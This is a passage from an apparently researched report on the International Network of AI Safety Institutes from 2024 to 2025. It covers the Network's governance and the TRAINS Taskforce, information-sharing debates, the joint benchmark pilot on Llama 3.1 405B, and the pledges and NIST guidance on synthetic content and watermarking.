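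There is a respectable case for leaving the figures out. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a commentary from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued shortly before the meeting that the acceptable level of risk is a question of values more than of evidence, and that the Network should leave it to others. A technical body can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but voters and their governments have to decide how much help is too much. The drawback is that ten governments may interpret the same result differently, and the members explicitly kept that freedom. Each one "retains flexibility" to conduct and adapt its assessments and to weigh risks against benefits under its own laws.

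Some of the six qualities also conflict with each other. An outsider can repeat a test of hacking ability only with its tasks and prompts, which a criminal would also want. The members acknowledge this conflict by asking for transparency "to the greatest extent possible" and for care with sensitive information. A comprehensive assessment, covering every consequence of large-scale use, including AI's possible contribution to the UN's development goals, could take longer than a developer is willing to wait.

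### What the United States gained as first chair

The US institute became the Network's first chair. NIST announced the role without specifying its duties, its term or how a successor would be chosen. The members were to discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" in San Francisco, but the mission statement, dated the second day of the meeting, addresses none of these and does not mention a chair.

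The most tangible gain was that American officials could arrange the meeting. They picked the date and the city, and they brought foreign testers together with the American companies whose models those testers wanted to examine. The title also gave the US institute, which was barely a year old and had no basis in law, a standing abroad that it did not yet have at home. It offered the influence over testing practices that CSIS had advised the US government to seek.

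The United States held the chair but shared control of the content. The European AI Office and the United Kingdom had coordinated the risk statement, and the US institute led the pilot test jointly with the British and Singaporean institutes. According to Adan and colleagues, the British and American institutes had been organizing meetings and passing on information in place of a secretariat, with help from the State Department. They add that the British institute, the best funded, had played a central supporting role across projects.

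Adan and colleagues also found that the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They described it as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity" and proposed three classes of membership to change that. Core members, with established institutes, would vote and lead working groups. Associates, just starting to work on AI safety, would join the groups without a vote. Companies, universities and international organizations could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent seats for Britain and the United States and one to three rotating seats.

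The proposal would have let the Network grow without giving every new member access to sensitive material, and it could have given China a place short of full membership. But it would have been awkward to introduce after the Network had formed. Kenya and Australia had joined as equals and had no institute in November 2024, so they might have lost their votes under the proposed criteria. The authors also warned that some countries could resent their rank. *Safer together*, a paper on the OECD's AI policy website, also calls for a central secretariat and sets out three ways to organize the Network.

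The members adopted no such structure in the documents they published at the meeting. An informal group had one advantage for the United States, which could lead it without asking Congress to approve a treaty or a budget line. But the informality also meant that American leadership depended on officials remaining willing to do the work.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On the day the meeting opened, the US institute announced a second group, this one entirely American. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce brings together federal agencies to test advanced models for dangers to national security and public safety. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the US institute as its chair and lists the initial participants:

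- the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency and the office for digital technology and AI
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The Taskforce's subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The agencies were to develop new evaluations and benchmarks, assess risks jointly and carry out red-teaming exercises. The arrangement gave the US institute, a dozen people at a measurement agency, access to national laboratory scientists who could judge whether a model's advice on enriching uranium was correct, which its own staff could not do. NIST presented the Taskforce as a way of carrying out the National Security Memorandum that Biden had signed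 four weeks earlier.

The Taskforce and the Network had the same chair and an overlapping subject, but different stated aims. The Network's members wanted AI safety to benefit "all of humanity", while the Taskforce was to maintain American leadership in AI and keep adversaries from misusing American technology. NIST described no channel between the two groups. The United States seems to have intended to do its most sensitive testing at home and bring more general methods to the Network, although officials did not announce such a division.

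By May 2026, the Taskforce had grown to include participants from more than ten agencies. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, describes it as the group that would evaluate unreleased models from leading American developers. According to the article, the Taskforce differs from NIST's other known groups because it can respond quickly and draws on several agencies.

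### What the institutes can afford to share

The mission statement's repeated "as appropriate" left open what information the members would share. This mattered most for the American and British institutes, which had access to models that the others could not obtain. In March 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed that institutes share useful information by default if it is neither proprietary nor otherwise sensitive, and if a leak could not help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. Institutes would decide unclear cases individually. If either concern clearly applied, they would withhold the information from the Network for the time being, and perhaps share it with a single trusted ally.

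| Recommendation | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from building an institute; research plans; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished research; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests, once the model is on the market |
| Hold back from the Network | Results of pre-release tests before the release; access to unreleased models; model weights, data and trade secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

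The security argument is that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and the network has ten members whose computer systems vary in quality. A leak can do harm even if no model weights are stolen, because an attacker can use the same elicitation methods as an evaluator. Results can also help a rival, which may learn only that some approach produced a surprisingly capable model but then knows where to direct its own research. Thurnherr adds that safety research often makes a system more reliable and therefore more useful, so an institute cannot simply share "safety" findings and withhold those about capabilities.

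The commercial argument depends on the tests being voluntary, because a developer that fears for its trade secrets can stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers would have no remedy. Adan and colleagues noted that the Network includes the European AI Office, which has regulatory powers. A company may be comfortable showing an unreleased model to NIST but less comfortable if the findings could reach that office. They also suspected that companies cooperated with the American and British governments largely because the companies were located in those countries and felt pressure from their governments. The Network as a whole could not exert such pressure, so Adan and colleagues advised against seeking pre-release access for all members.

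But sharing also brings the benefits that American officials had cited for the Network: fewer conflicting demands on developers and less duplicated work. It also gives developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Thurnherr argued, however, that some duplication is useful while a field is new, because if all ten institutes adopt one method, none of them is likely to discover that it is wrong.

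The framework is sensible at the extremes, since few people would object to sharing a definition of an AI incident or to withholding model weights. The middle category is harder because it includes detailed evaluation methods, which members need to reproduce each other's tests. Thurnherr acknowledged that the categories were too broad and that two evaluation results could differ greatly in sensitivity. The apparent agreement with Adan and colleagues is weaker support than it seems, because they adapted their list of low-risk information from a draft of Thurnherr's paper.

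The framework would also leave the other eight members without early warning of dangerous models. A warning is most valuable before a model is released, which is when Thurnherr would have the American and British institutes keep their results from the Network. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet test followed this bilateral pattern, with the two institutes examining the model in advance and publishing their findings in the week of the San Francisco meeting. Membership on these terms would still offer governments such as Kenya's or Australia's better methods and earlier discussion.

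Secure channels could ease the problem but not remove it. Adan and colleagues suggested protocols like those that national financial intelligence units use to exchange information about money laundering, and they hoped for progress in San Francisco. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), published eight months later, says that the institutes "will need to set up" secure systems for exchanging information.

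### Doubts about American support

The meeting took place two weeks after the presidential election. Speakers in the opening session barely mentioned Donald Trump, Axios reported, but the result was on many participants' minds. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, under which the Commerce Department had set up the US institute. According to GovTech, participants were weighing the risk that the new administration would act alone, as Trump had done in his first term when he left international agreements on climate and nuclear weapons. Trump had not said what he would do with the institute itself, and his transition team did not answer reporters' emails that week, according to SecurityWeek.

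The hosts responded by stressing support from both parties. They showed recorded messages from Schumer, a Democrat, and the Republican senator Todd Young, who called global collaboration "essential". Kelly told Axios that members of both parties had voted to fund the institute and backed legislation to authorize it. Raimondo said that dangerous AI was in no party's interest. These statements were evidence of support in Congress, which had still not passed the authorizing law, but none came from the people who would run the Commerce Department from January.

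Some outside experts expected little change in the institute's work. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, saw no reason to expect "a 180" because the two parties' policies already overlapped. Trump had signed orders on AI research and on trustworthy AI in government during the first term, and Biden's administration had kept those policies. Industry groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft wanted the institute to survive. Elon Musk's position was harder to predict. Musk, a close adviser to Trump, had warned for years about the dangers of AI but was about to lead a commission to cut government spending.

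*Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (Haven, 2024), published on the opening day, advised the Network on how to keep the United States as a member. It recommended concentrating on extreme risks, such as AI that helps to make biological or nuclear weapons, because Musk cared about these and both he and Trump disliked talk of bias and fairness. It also recommended that the Network present itself as a place for sharing test methods, avoid anything that looked like regulation, and not admit China as a full member. The mission statement was already in line with much of this advice, since it was technical in tone and made no regulatory demands. However, it did not concentrate on extreme risks, and its emphasis on inclusion was unlikely to impress the incoming administration.

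In a letter of 21 November to the attorney general, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, attacked the administration for coordinating with Britain and the European Union on AI without explicit direction from Congress. He also complained that it had not given Congress the April memorandum with Britain, and argued that tying American policy to foreign agendas would put the country behind China. The letter's immediate target was a separate conference on developers' safety policies, which the British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, were about to open in San Francisco as the Network's meeting ended. Cruz argued that the law required the nonprofit to register as a foreign agent, and asked the Justice Department for its records on the matter. The letter mentions the Network only in passing, but Cruz's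 objection to working with British and European officials applied equally to the Network, since Britain and the European Union were both members.

Clara Chappaz, the French AI minister, was already preparing for the Paris summit. At a briefing on the meeting's second day, reporters asked what would happen if the United States pulled out of it. Chappaz answered, "Everyone needs to be around the table," and said everyone would be invited.

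## October and November 2024: the first joint test of an AI model

The delegates in San Francisco also had a joint test to discuss. In the weeks before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had put the same public questions to the same model and compared their scores. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' account of the exercise, calls it a "proof-of-concept". The institutes wanted to find out what goes wrong when several governments test one model, and did not expect to learn much about the model itself.

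### The model, the questions and the software

The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that the American company Meta had released in July 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers rated it about equal to GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Llama's weights were public, so the institutes needed no special access from Meta. The three benchmarks they chose were also public.

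| Benchmark | Task | Institutes that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve arithmetic word problems at grade-school level | US, UK, Singapore |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Answer questions about a short passage, or recognize that the passage gives no answer | US, UK, Singapore |
| MMMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in fourteen languages | US |

Technical staff met every week during October and November. Each team recorded its settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word.

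The institutes also used two software packages for running tests, Inspect and Moonshot. The British institute had built Inspect and made it freely available in May 2024 (UK government, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, 2024). Moonshot came from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and, according to the OECD's *Project Moonshot*, combines benchmarks with tools for red-teaming. Running a benchmark requires code that puts its questions to a model and marks the replies, and two programmers can write this code differently. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire of the British institute wrote that organizations kept their versions to themselves, which duplicated work and prevented outsiders from checking it. Using both packages in the pilot was a sensible way to look for such differences, but the institutes did not publish separate scores for Inspect and Moonshot,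 so their figures do not show how much the choice of software matters.

The members acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably saturated. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) put the leading models' score on GSM8K at about 95%. Saturation helps in a trial of testing methods, because the testers already know roughly what a good model should score. An institute that gets a much lower figure has reason to suspect its own procedure.

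### GSM8K: a gap that came from the software

OpenAI researchers created GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems, and reserved about 1,000 of them for testing. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon. The cows gave 200 gallons in all, so she sold 176 and earned $616.

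All three institutes used "eight-shot" prompting, which means they showed the model eight solved problems before each new one. They also had it reason in writing before answering, a technique called chain of thought. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 percentage points.

| Institute | First score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
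| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% (± 0.6) | no change reported |
| United States | 96.4% (± 0.5) | no change reported |
| Highest minus lowest | 6.5 points | 1.6 points |

To find the cause, the teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the model's replies together. They traced the differences to two settings. The first was answer parsing, the way a program finds the final answer in the model's reply. For example, if the model ended the milk problem with "She earned $616 by selling 176 gallons," a program that takes the last number in the reply would record 176 and mark a correct solution wrong. The second was the token limit, which caps the reply's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the limit cut the model off after it had added up the 200 gallons, the program would find no final answer or would record 200 as the answer. Both examples are hypothetical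 because the institutes did not publish the replies in question.

After the correction, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points and the spread among the three institutes shrank by three quarters. The share of answers marked wrong in Singapore's run fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test. Meta's researchers had reported a score of 96.8% with the same number of examples and written reasoning, which also suggests the corrected figure is right.

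The British and American results differ by the remaining 1.6 points. The margins in the table are about the size of one standard error for a test of this length. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of 0.6² + 0.5², or about 0.8 points. The gap is twice that, which is near the limit of what chance would plausibly produce. The British team's different set of solved examples may also have contributed. The benchmark, GSM8K, is also too flawed to support fine distinctions. Vendrow and colleagues estimate that about 5% of its questions are faulty, including one in which a farm has ten stalls at the beginning and twenty at the end.

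### SQuAD 2.0: a gap that came from the prompts

The second benchmark tests reading, and the institutes used it to see how readily the model "hallucinates", or gives a realistic but incorrect answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, took an existing set of questions about short passages and paid people online to write more than 50,000 new ones that the passages do not answer. The right response to these is to decline to answer, and they make up about half the questions in the parts of the benchmark used for testing. For example, one passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, but does not name the treaty. A careless reader asked for the treaty's name may answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

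Replies to such questions can be partly right, so the benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the words in the reference answer that the model included. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is which law dates from 1940, and the reference answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act". The model replies, "The law from 1940 is the Bald Eagle Protection Act." The scoring program ignores "the", leaving eight words, four of which match the reference answer. Precision is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, recall is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 67%. The reply is correct, but it loses a third of the credit because it is a full sentence. The act's name alone would have scored 100%. For a question that the passage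 does not answer, declining scores 100% and anything else scores zero. The model's overall F1 is the average across all questions.

This time the three teams deliberately wrote their prompts differently.

| Institute | Solved examples shown | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Yes | Prescriptive, refined for this benchmark | 82.7% (± 0.3) |
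| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3% (± 0.4) |

The American score is 9.4 points above the British one, far more than the margins of error. Neither team showed the model any examples, so the likely causes are the reasoning and the instructions. Reasoning lets the model check whether the passage supports an answer before giving it. Detailed instructions can require the model to copy the shortest possible phrase and to decline in exactly the form that the scoring program recognizes. In the example above, an instruction to give only the name would raise the score from 67% to 100% without improving the model's understanding of the passage. The institutes did not test the two changes separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed. Singapore's four examples are the most obvious explanation for its lead of 4.2 points over Britain, since examples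 also show a model what form of answer the tester expects.

Llama looks better with the American prompt, scoring 6.8 points below human readers, than with the British prompt, where it scored 16.2 points below them. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human readers at 89.5% and calculated that a program that declined every question would get 48.9%. The gaps don't measure how often Llama hallucinated, because F1 penalizes wordy answers as well as invented ones. The institutes did not publish the share of unanswerable questions for which the model made something up. Some of the questions are also bad, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Vendrow and colleagues found problems in up to 30% of the examples in three reading benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0.

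The teams could correct the Singaporean score on GSM8K, which had been a mistake. None of the three scores on SQuAD 2.0 was a mistake of that kind. The American figure is the best guide to what the model can do when an expert prepares the prompt, while the British figure is closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes' answer was to report the range of scores across different prompts and to record how each team had arrived at its own. They added that the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test. It remains unclear whether the American team refined its prompt on the same questions that produced its score. If it did, 82.7% would be somewhat too high.

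### MMMLU: fourteen languages, with examples in one

The US institute ran the third benchmark alone. It is a translation of MMLU, an English collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, computer science and law. OpenAI had professional translators put the test questions into fourteen languages (Makaryan, 2024, *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages*). Human translation avoids many of the errors of machine translation, but it doesn't change the content, so the Swahili version still includes questions about American law.

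Llama did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in Yoruba and Swahili. These are "low-resource" languages, for which little digital text is available to train a model. The result was predictable, since only about 8% of the text in Meta's final training mix was multilingual. The institutes published no scores by language, but a later study gives an idea of how large the gap might be. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had derived from Llama, on the same benchmark. The model answered 84% of the questions correctly in English, 63% in Swahili and 40% in Yoruba.

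The test had a weakness that may have exaggerated the gap. The American team gave the model worked examples of reasoning for every question, but only in English, so a question in Yoruba came with examples in a different language. At an online round table, members of the Network suggested working with native speakers and writing the examples in all fourteen languages.

Research since then supports only part of that suggestion. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (Tu, Xue and Shi, 2025) compared example questions in English with examples in the language of the test. On school mathematics in four low-resource languages, switching from English examples to ones in the test language raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 44.2% to 54.9%. But the worked solutions in those examples stayed in English. When Zhao and colleagues steered models into reasoning in the language of the question,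 accuracy often fell. Qwen3-14B dropped from 48% to 24% in Swahili and from 42% to 20% in Yoruba. If Llama imitated Swahili examples by reasoning in Swahili, the proposed remedy could lower its score. A better test would vary the language of the questions and the language of the reasoning separately. Both studies used much smaller models than Llama 3.1 405B, which might have performed better.

Native speakers would also have been useful for spotting bad translations and misunderstood answers. Kenya, a Network member, is a Swahili-speaking country, but there is no record that it contributed to this part of the pilot. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced every member's part in the Network's joint tests and found that the published account names only the three lead institutes. The other seven members gave unspecified "input".

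### What two governments need before they can compare scores

If the members had agreed to require a warning about invented answers on any model with an F1 score below 80% on SQuAD 2.0, Llama would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore, even though the weights and questions were the same. Such a threshold is meaningless unless it also specifies the prompt, the number of examples, the length limit and the marking method. The institutes listed other details that can change a result, such as the computers the model runs on and whether its host has compressed it.

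They discussed "pre-registration", in which testers write down their plan before they see any results, and wanted members to agree on how to report negative results. Pre-registration would have exposed the different token limits in advance. It would also stop a team from trying many prompts and publishing only the most flattering score. But it cannot settle which prompt is right. If every member had to use the same set-up, any hidden fault in it would affect all their results.

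The fault in GSM8K was also unusually easy to find because the questions, the model and Meta's own score were all public, and nothing in the logs was secret. When institutes test an unreleased model for help with biological weapons, security rules or the developer's contract may prevent them from exchanging logs. There would probably be no published score to check their results against either. An institute could then report a figure as wrong as Singapore's first one without being able to detect the error. The pilot is good evidence that shared logs can resolve a disagreement between testers, but it does not show that institutes could share logs from such sensitive tests.

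The pilot also provided no evidence about dangerous capabilities. It tested school arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge, which have very little bearing on whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, and the institutes said that they were not aiming for "safety-oriented results". According to NIST, the pilot was meant to prepare for broader joint exercises before the Paris summit. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next one.

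The American and British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published the same week, did examine such dangers, and before the model's release, but it took place outside the Network. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate tests by the two institutes. The American institute used 40 cybersecurity challenges, and the British institute used a different set of 47. Their results therefore could not show whether two governments would give the same model the same score, the question the Network's pilot had addressed.

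## November 2024 to July 2025: money and a research agenda for synthetic content

The Network's first shared research topic was synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. It was the only topic on the San Francisco programme for which governments and foundations promised money. The members outlined a research agenda in November 2024. Australia and Canada led the full version, which came out in July 2025. Between those dates, the Trump administration dismantled the agency that had made the American pledge.

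### Why synthetic content came first

American officials justified the focus on synthetic content by pointing to harms that were already happening. In October 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* called on funders and researchers to take up the subject. It listed child sexual abuse imagery, fraud, impersonation and copyright violations, and warned that fakes could also undermine trust in genuine information. NIST added that generative AI had made such material easier, faster and cheaper than ever to produce in bulk. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, the outside experts who met with the AI Safety Institute that September had also called malign uses of synthetic content a concerning risk.

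Officials did not publicly compare fraud and abuse imagery with AI-assisted biological weapons or the loss of control over AI systems, so the reasons for putting fraud and abuse imagery first have to be inferred. One is that the American work was already well advanced. President Biden's 2023 executive order had given NIST assignments on the subject. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024), which had been released as a draft for public comment in April, was ready for release at the meeting, so the United States could offer its partners something finished. The U.S. State Department's *United States Interagency Task Force to Advance International Engagement on Content Authentication* (2024) also describes a group of federal agencies, led by the department, that worked abroad to promote technical standards for labeling content.

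Agreement was also easier to reach on synthetic content. In the July agenda, the members noted "broad agreement" that AI-generated child abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent are unacceptable. Ten governments would have found it much harder to agree on how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Research on watermarks also involves fewer secrets than research on weapons, and the United States gave its national security testing to the domestic TRAINS Taskforce rather than to the network.

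The choice left room for the Network to work on graver dangers. Slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute list synthetic content as "Track 1" of the Network's work, alongside tracks for testing AI systems and assessing the risks of advanced ones. Either of the other tracks could cover weapons or loss of control.

Reactions to the choice of synthetic content were friendly or indirect. In *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, praised the meeting and its funding for research against deepfakes and fraud. Before the meeting, Adan and colleagues had organized their advice to the Network around standards, information sharing, evaluations and joint funding, with no heading for synthetic content. Haven's advice to concentrate on extreme risks comes closest to an objection. There is a good argument for that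 advice, since technology companies and child protection groups were already working on fakes, while few organizations outside government can test whether a model helps to build a weapon. But the members could not easily share such tests, so weapons testing was a poor choice for a first joint project.

### How the pledges add up to "more than $11 million"

Three governments and three private funders made pledges. The amounts and terms come from NIST's fact sheet of 20 November 2024.

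| Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8 million in the current fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, "including" research on synthetic content |
| Australia, through its national science agency, CSIRO | A$2.2 million ($1.42 million) a year | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| Republic of Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting synthetic content, and preventing and reducing its risks |
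| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the research agenda |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Safeguards against risks to security and public safety from what models produce |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 in 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

NIST did not show how it had arrived at its total of "more than $11 million", but the sum works if the annual pledges count for one year each:

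3.8 + 1.42 + 1.8 + 3 + 1 + 0.25 = $11.27 million

The headline figure understated the Korean government's pledge of $7.2 million over four years. Counting all of it adds $5.4 million and brings the total to $16.67 million. That total still includes only one year of Australian money, for which NIST gave no end date.

The American pledge, $3.8 million from USAID, made up a third of the one-year total. It was foreign aid for building up skills, research and the use of AI in poorer countries. Research on synthetic content was only one part of that, and NIST gave no figure for it, but the trade news site MeriTalk reported the whole amount as money for synthetic content research. Without the USAID money, the one-year total is $7.47 million. The other seven members of the Network pledged nothing in November.

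### What became of the pledges

NIST wrote that the United States was "designating" the USAID money for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. After designating money, an agency still has to obligate it, usually by signing a grant or contract, before it can pay anyone. USAID had about two months to obligate the money before the new administration suspended all foreign aid programs in January 2025.

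On 26 February the State Department announced that it had terminated 5,800 USAID awards, according to Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Guts Foreign Aid* (2025). The administration then gave Congress what seems to be a complete list of programs, with 5,341 terminated (86% of the total) and 898 still active, as Devex's *Trump administration to kill 5,341 USAID programs, keep 898* reported. The Center for Global Development found that USAID's spending in Yemen, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan and Somalia fell by more than 40% in the fiscal year, and its new obligations by more than 60%. The agency's 2022 plan for AI, which had called for responsible AI and a say for developing countries, also disappeared, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down*.

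No grant or contract from the $3.8 million is publicly known. Given the timing, probably little or none of the money reached researchers, although cuts on this scale do not prove what happened to this small designation.

The AI Safety Fund's pledge is the easiest to trace. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors had set up the fund in 2023 with just over $10 million, so the pledge was roughly a tenth of its money. Four weeks after the San Francisco meeting, the fund's *RFP* (2024) invited proposals of up to $500,000 each for research on AI agents. "Synthetic media authentication" was one of five suggested topics, and the fund wanted tests of how well watermarks and similar marks withstand removal and forgery. But reviewers were to judge a proposal's impact by whether it would secure interactions with agents or help to evaluate their safety, so a project that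 tested watermarks on photographs, however good, would have done badly on that criterion.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum, an association of large AI developers, had taken over the fund after its previous manager announced its own closure. Most of the 11 project titles concern AI agents, biological threats or cyberattacks, and none mentions synthetic content, watermarks or deepfakes. The fund could still argue that it kept its pledge, which covered safeguards against dangerous "model outputs" in general, because one grant pays for automated red-teaming on biosecurity. The remaining money is for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

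There is no known record of spending under the Korean, Knight and Omidyar pledges of November 2024, only of projects on similar subjects. VentureSquare's *DeepBrain AI Joins the Ministry of Science and ICT's International Joint Research* reported that South Korea's science ministry supports an international project on detecting deepfakes, which runs until August 2028 and includes two research partners from Singapore. The Knight Foundation gave money to IPIE, an international panel that assesses research on the information environment. No published source connects either the project or the grant to the pledges.

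It is unconfirmed whether CSIRO spent its A$2.2 million a year. NIST wrote that Australia "is investing" the money, which could describe research CSIRO had already planned. Australia did stay active on the subject. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources says a later AI safety agreement with Canada builds on the two countries' joint work on AI-generated content.

Canada made no pledge in San Francisco, but its later projects are easier to identify than those of any government that did. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI, describes government research on detecting deepfakes and a research network, started in November 2025, on synthetic content in the Canadian justice system.

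### NIST AI 100-4: watermarks, metadata and detectors

The American guidance surveys techniques, all of them voluntary. NIST uses the term "digital content transparency" for methods of recording and finding out where content came from. These methods either attach information to the content or examine it afterwards for signs that AI was used.

A watermark is information hidden or displayed in the content itself, for example in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words. Suppose a chatbot is programmed to favor a secret list of half the words in its vocabulary. An ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 words from the list, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 130 of them is more than four standard deviations above that average, so someone who knows the list can be fairly sure that the chatbot wrote it. But if a user translates the text into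 another language, the words change and the pattern disappears.

Metadata is stored alongside the content instead. A camera or an AI image generator can attach a record of when and how it made a picture and sign it cryptographically, so that later tampering with the record can be detected. The record can hold more detail than most watermarks, but it can be lost when the picture moves between platforms. NIST therefore suggests combining signed metadata with a hidden watermark that remains if the metadata is lost.

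Some detectors look for other traces of AI work without the maker's cooperation, but they make more mistakes. In a made-up example, a teacher checks 200 essays, 20 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It flags 18 AI essays and 9 honest ones, so a third of the accused students did nothing wrong. The example shows why NIST considers such detectors better suited to analysts than to the general public.

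For sexual abuse imagery, NIST focuses on prevention because labeling the images does not undo the harm. The guidance covers filtering such images out of training data, blocking requests for them and outputs that contain them, and sharing digital fingerprints ("hashes") of known images so that platforms can recognize copies.

NIST acknowledged that researchers had not fully examined how well many of these techniques work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. A correct label can also mislead, since a genuine photograph used in a false context still passes every technical check.

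### From the November outline to the July agenda

The funders made their pledges in response to an outline, of which NIST published only a summary. The AI Safety Fund stopped taking proposals on 31 January 2025, and the full agenda appeared on 14 July, the date on the version from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). Most of the agenda's suggestions therefore came too late to guide the first funding. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the same text under the same title (2025). The agenda has four research areas with 15 possible subtopics, in no order of importance.

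| Subject | Outline, November 2024 | Agenda, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Develop safeguards against harmful synthetic content | Evaluate and improve them, including after users retrain a model or combine text with images |
| Existing transparency techniques | Understand their security and robustness | Also test privacy, reliability and accessibility; build benchmarks for removing and forging watermarks |
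| New techniques | Explore them | Watermarks that survive translation, fairer detectors, people and detectors working together |
| Effects on society | Encouraged as an approach, with no topic of its own | A separate area: public trust, how people use labels, effects outside rich countries |

The area on society is the main addition, although the U.S. AI Safety Institute had already asked in the October call to action for social science research on trust and on how labeling might affect information internationally.

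The agenda is most useful for its account of where the techniques fail. The members cite research showing that attackers can defeat even the "strongest" watermarks, but also researchers who think that watermarks can be reliable against less sophisticated adversaries and can reduce harm at scale. Both can be true, because a watermark's value depends on the opponent. One that stops a careless fraudster may do nothing against a hostile intelligence service. A watermark that nobody can remove also creates a privacy risk, because people cannot remove any personal information it contains and others could use it to track them.

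Labels can also harm honest people. An attacker could attach a false record of origin to a fake or use the system to discredit genuine footage. There is also no agreed point at which editing turns a real photograph into an AI-generated one. Detectors are more likely to flag English essays by non-native speakers, so the 5% error rate in the example above would not be the same for all students.

The members were concerned that fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular use) can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm. They wanted benchmarks for this and a way to check that nobody has secretly removed a model's safeguards. They also wanted more independent research on preventing sexual imagery, because companies with large resources do much of the existing work. One method they mentioned, "concept erasing", retrains an image generator to suppress sexual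 images while keeping the quality of its other images.

The agenda names nine supporters, every member of the Network except the United States. The nine would use it as a reference in planning their work but would not be bound by it. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the United States sent a representative to the directors' meeting in Vancouver that month, so it had not left the Network. Neither the agenda nor the department's account of the meeting gives a reason for the absence of the United States from the list of supporters.

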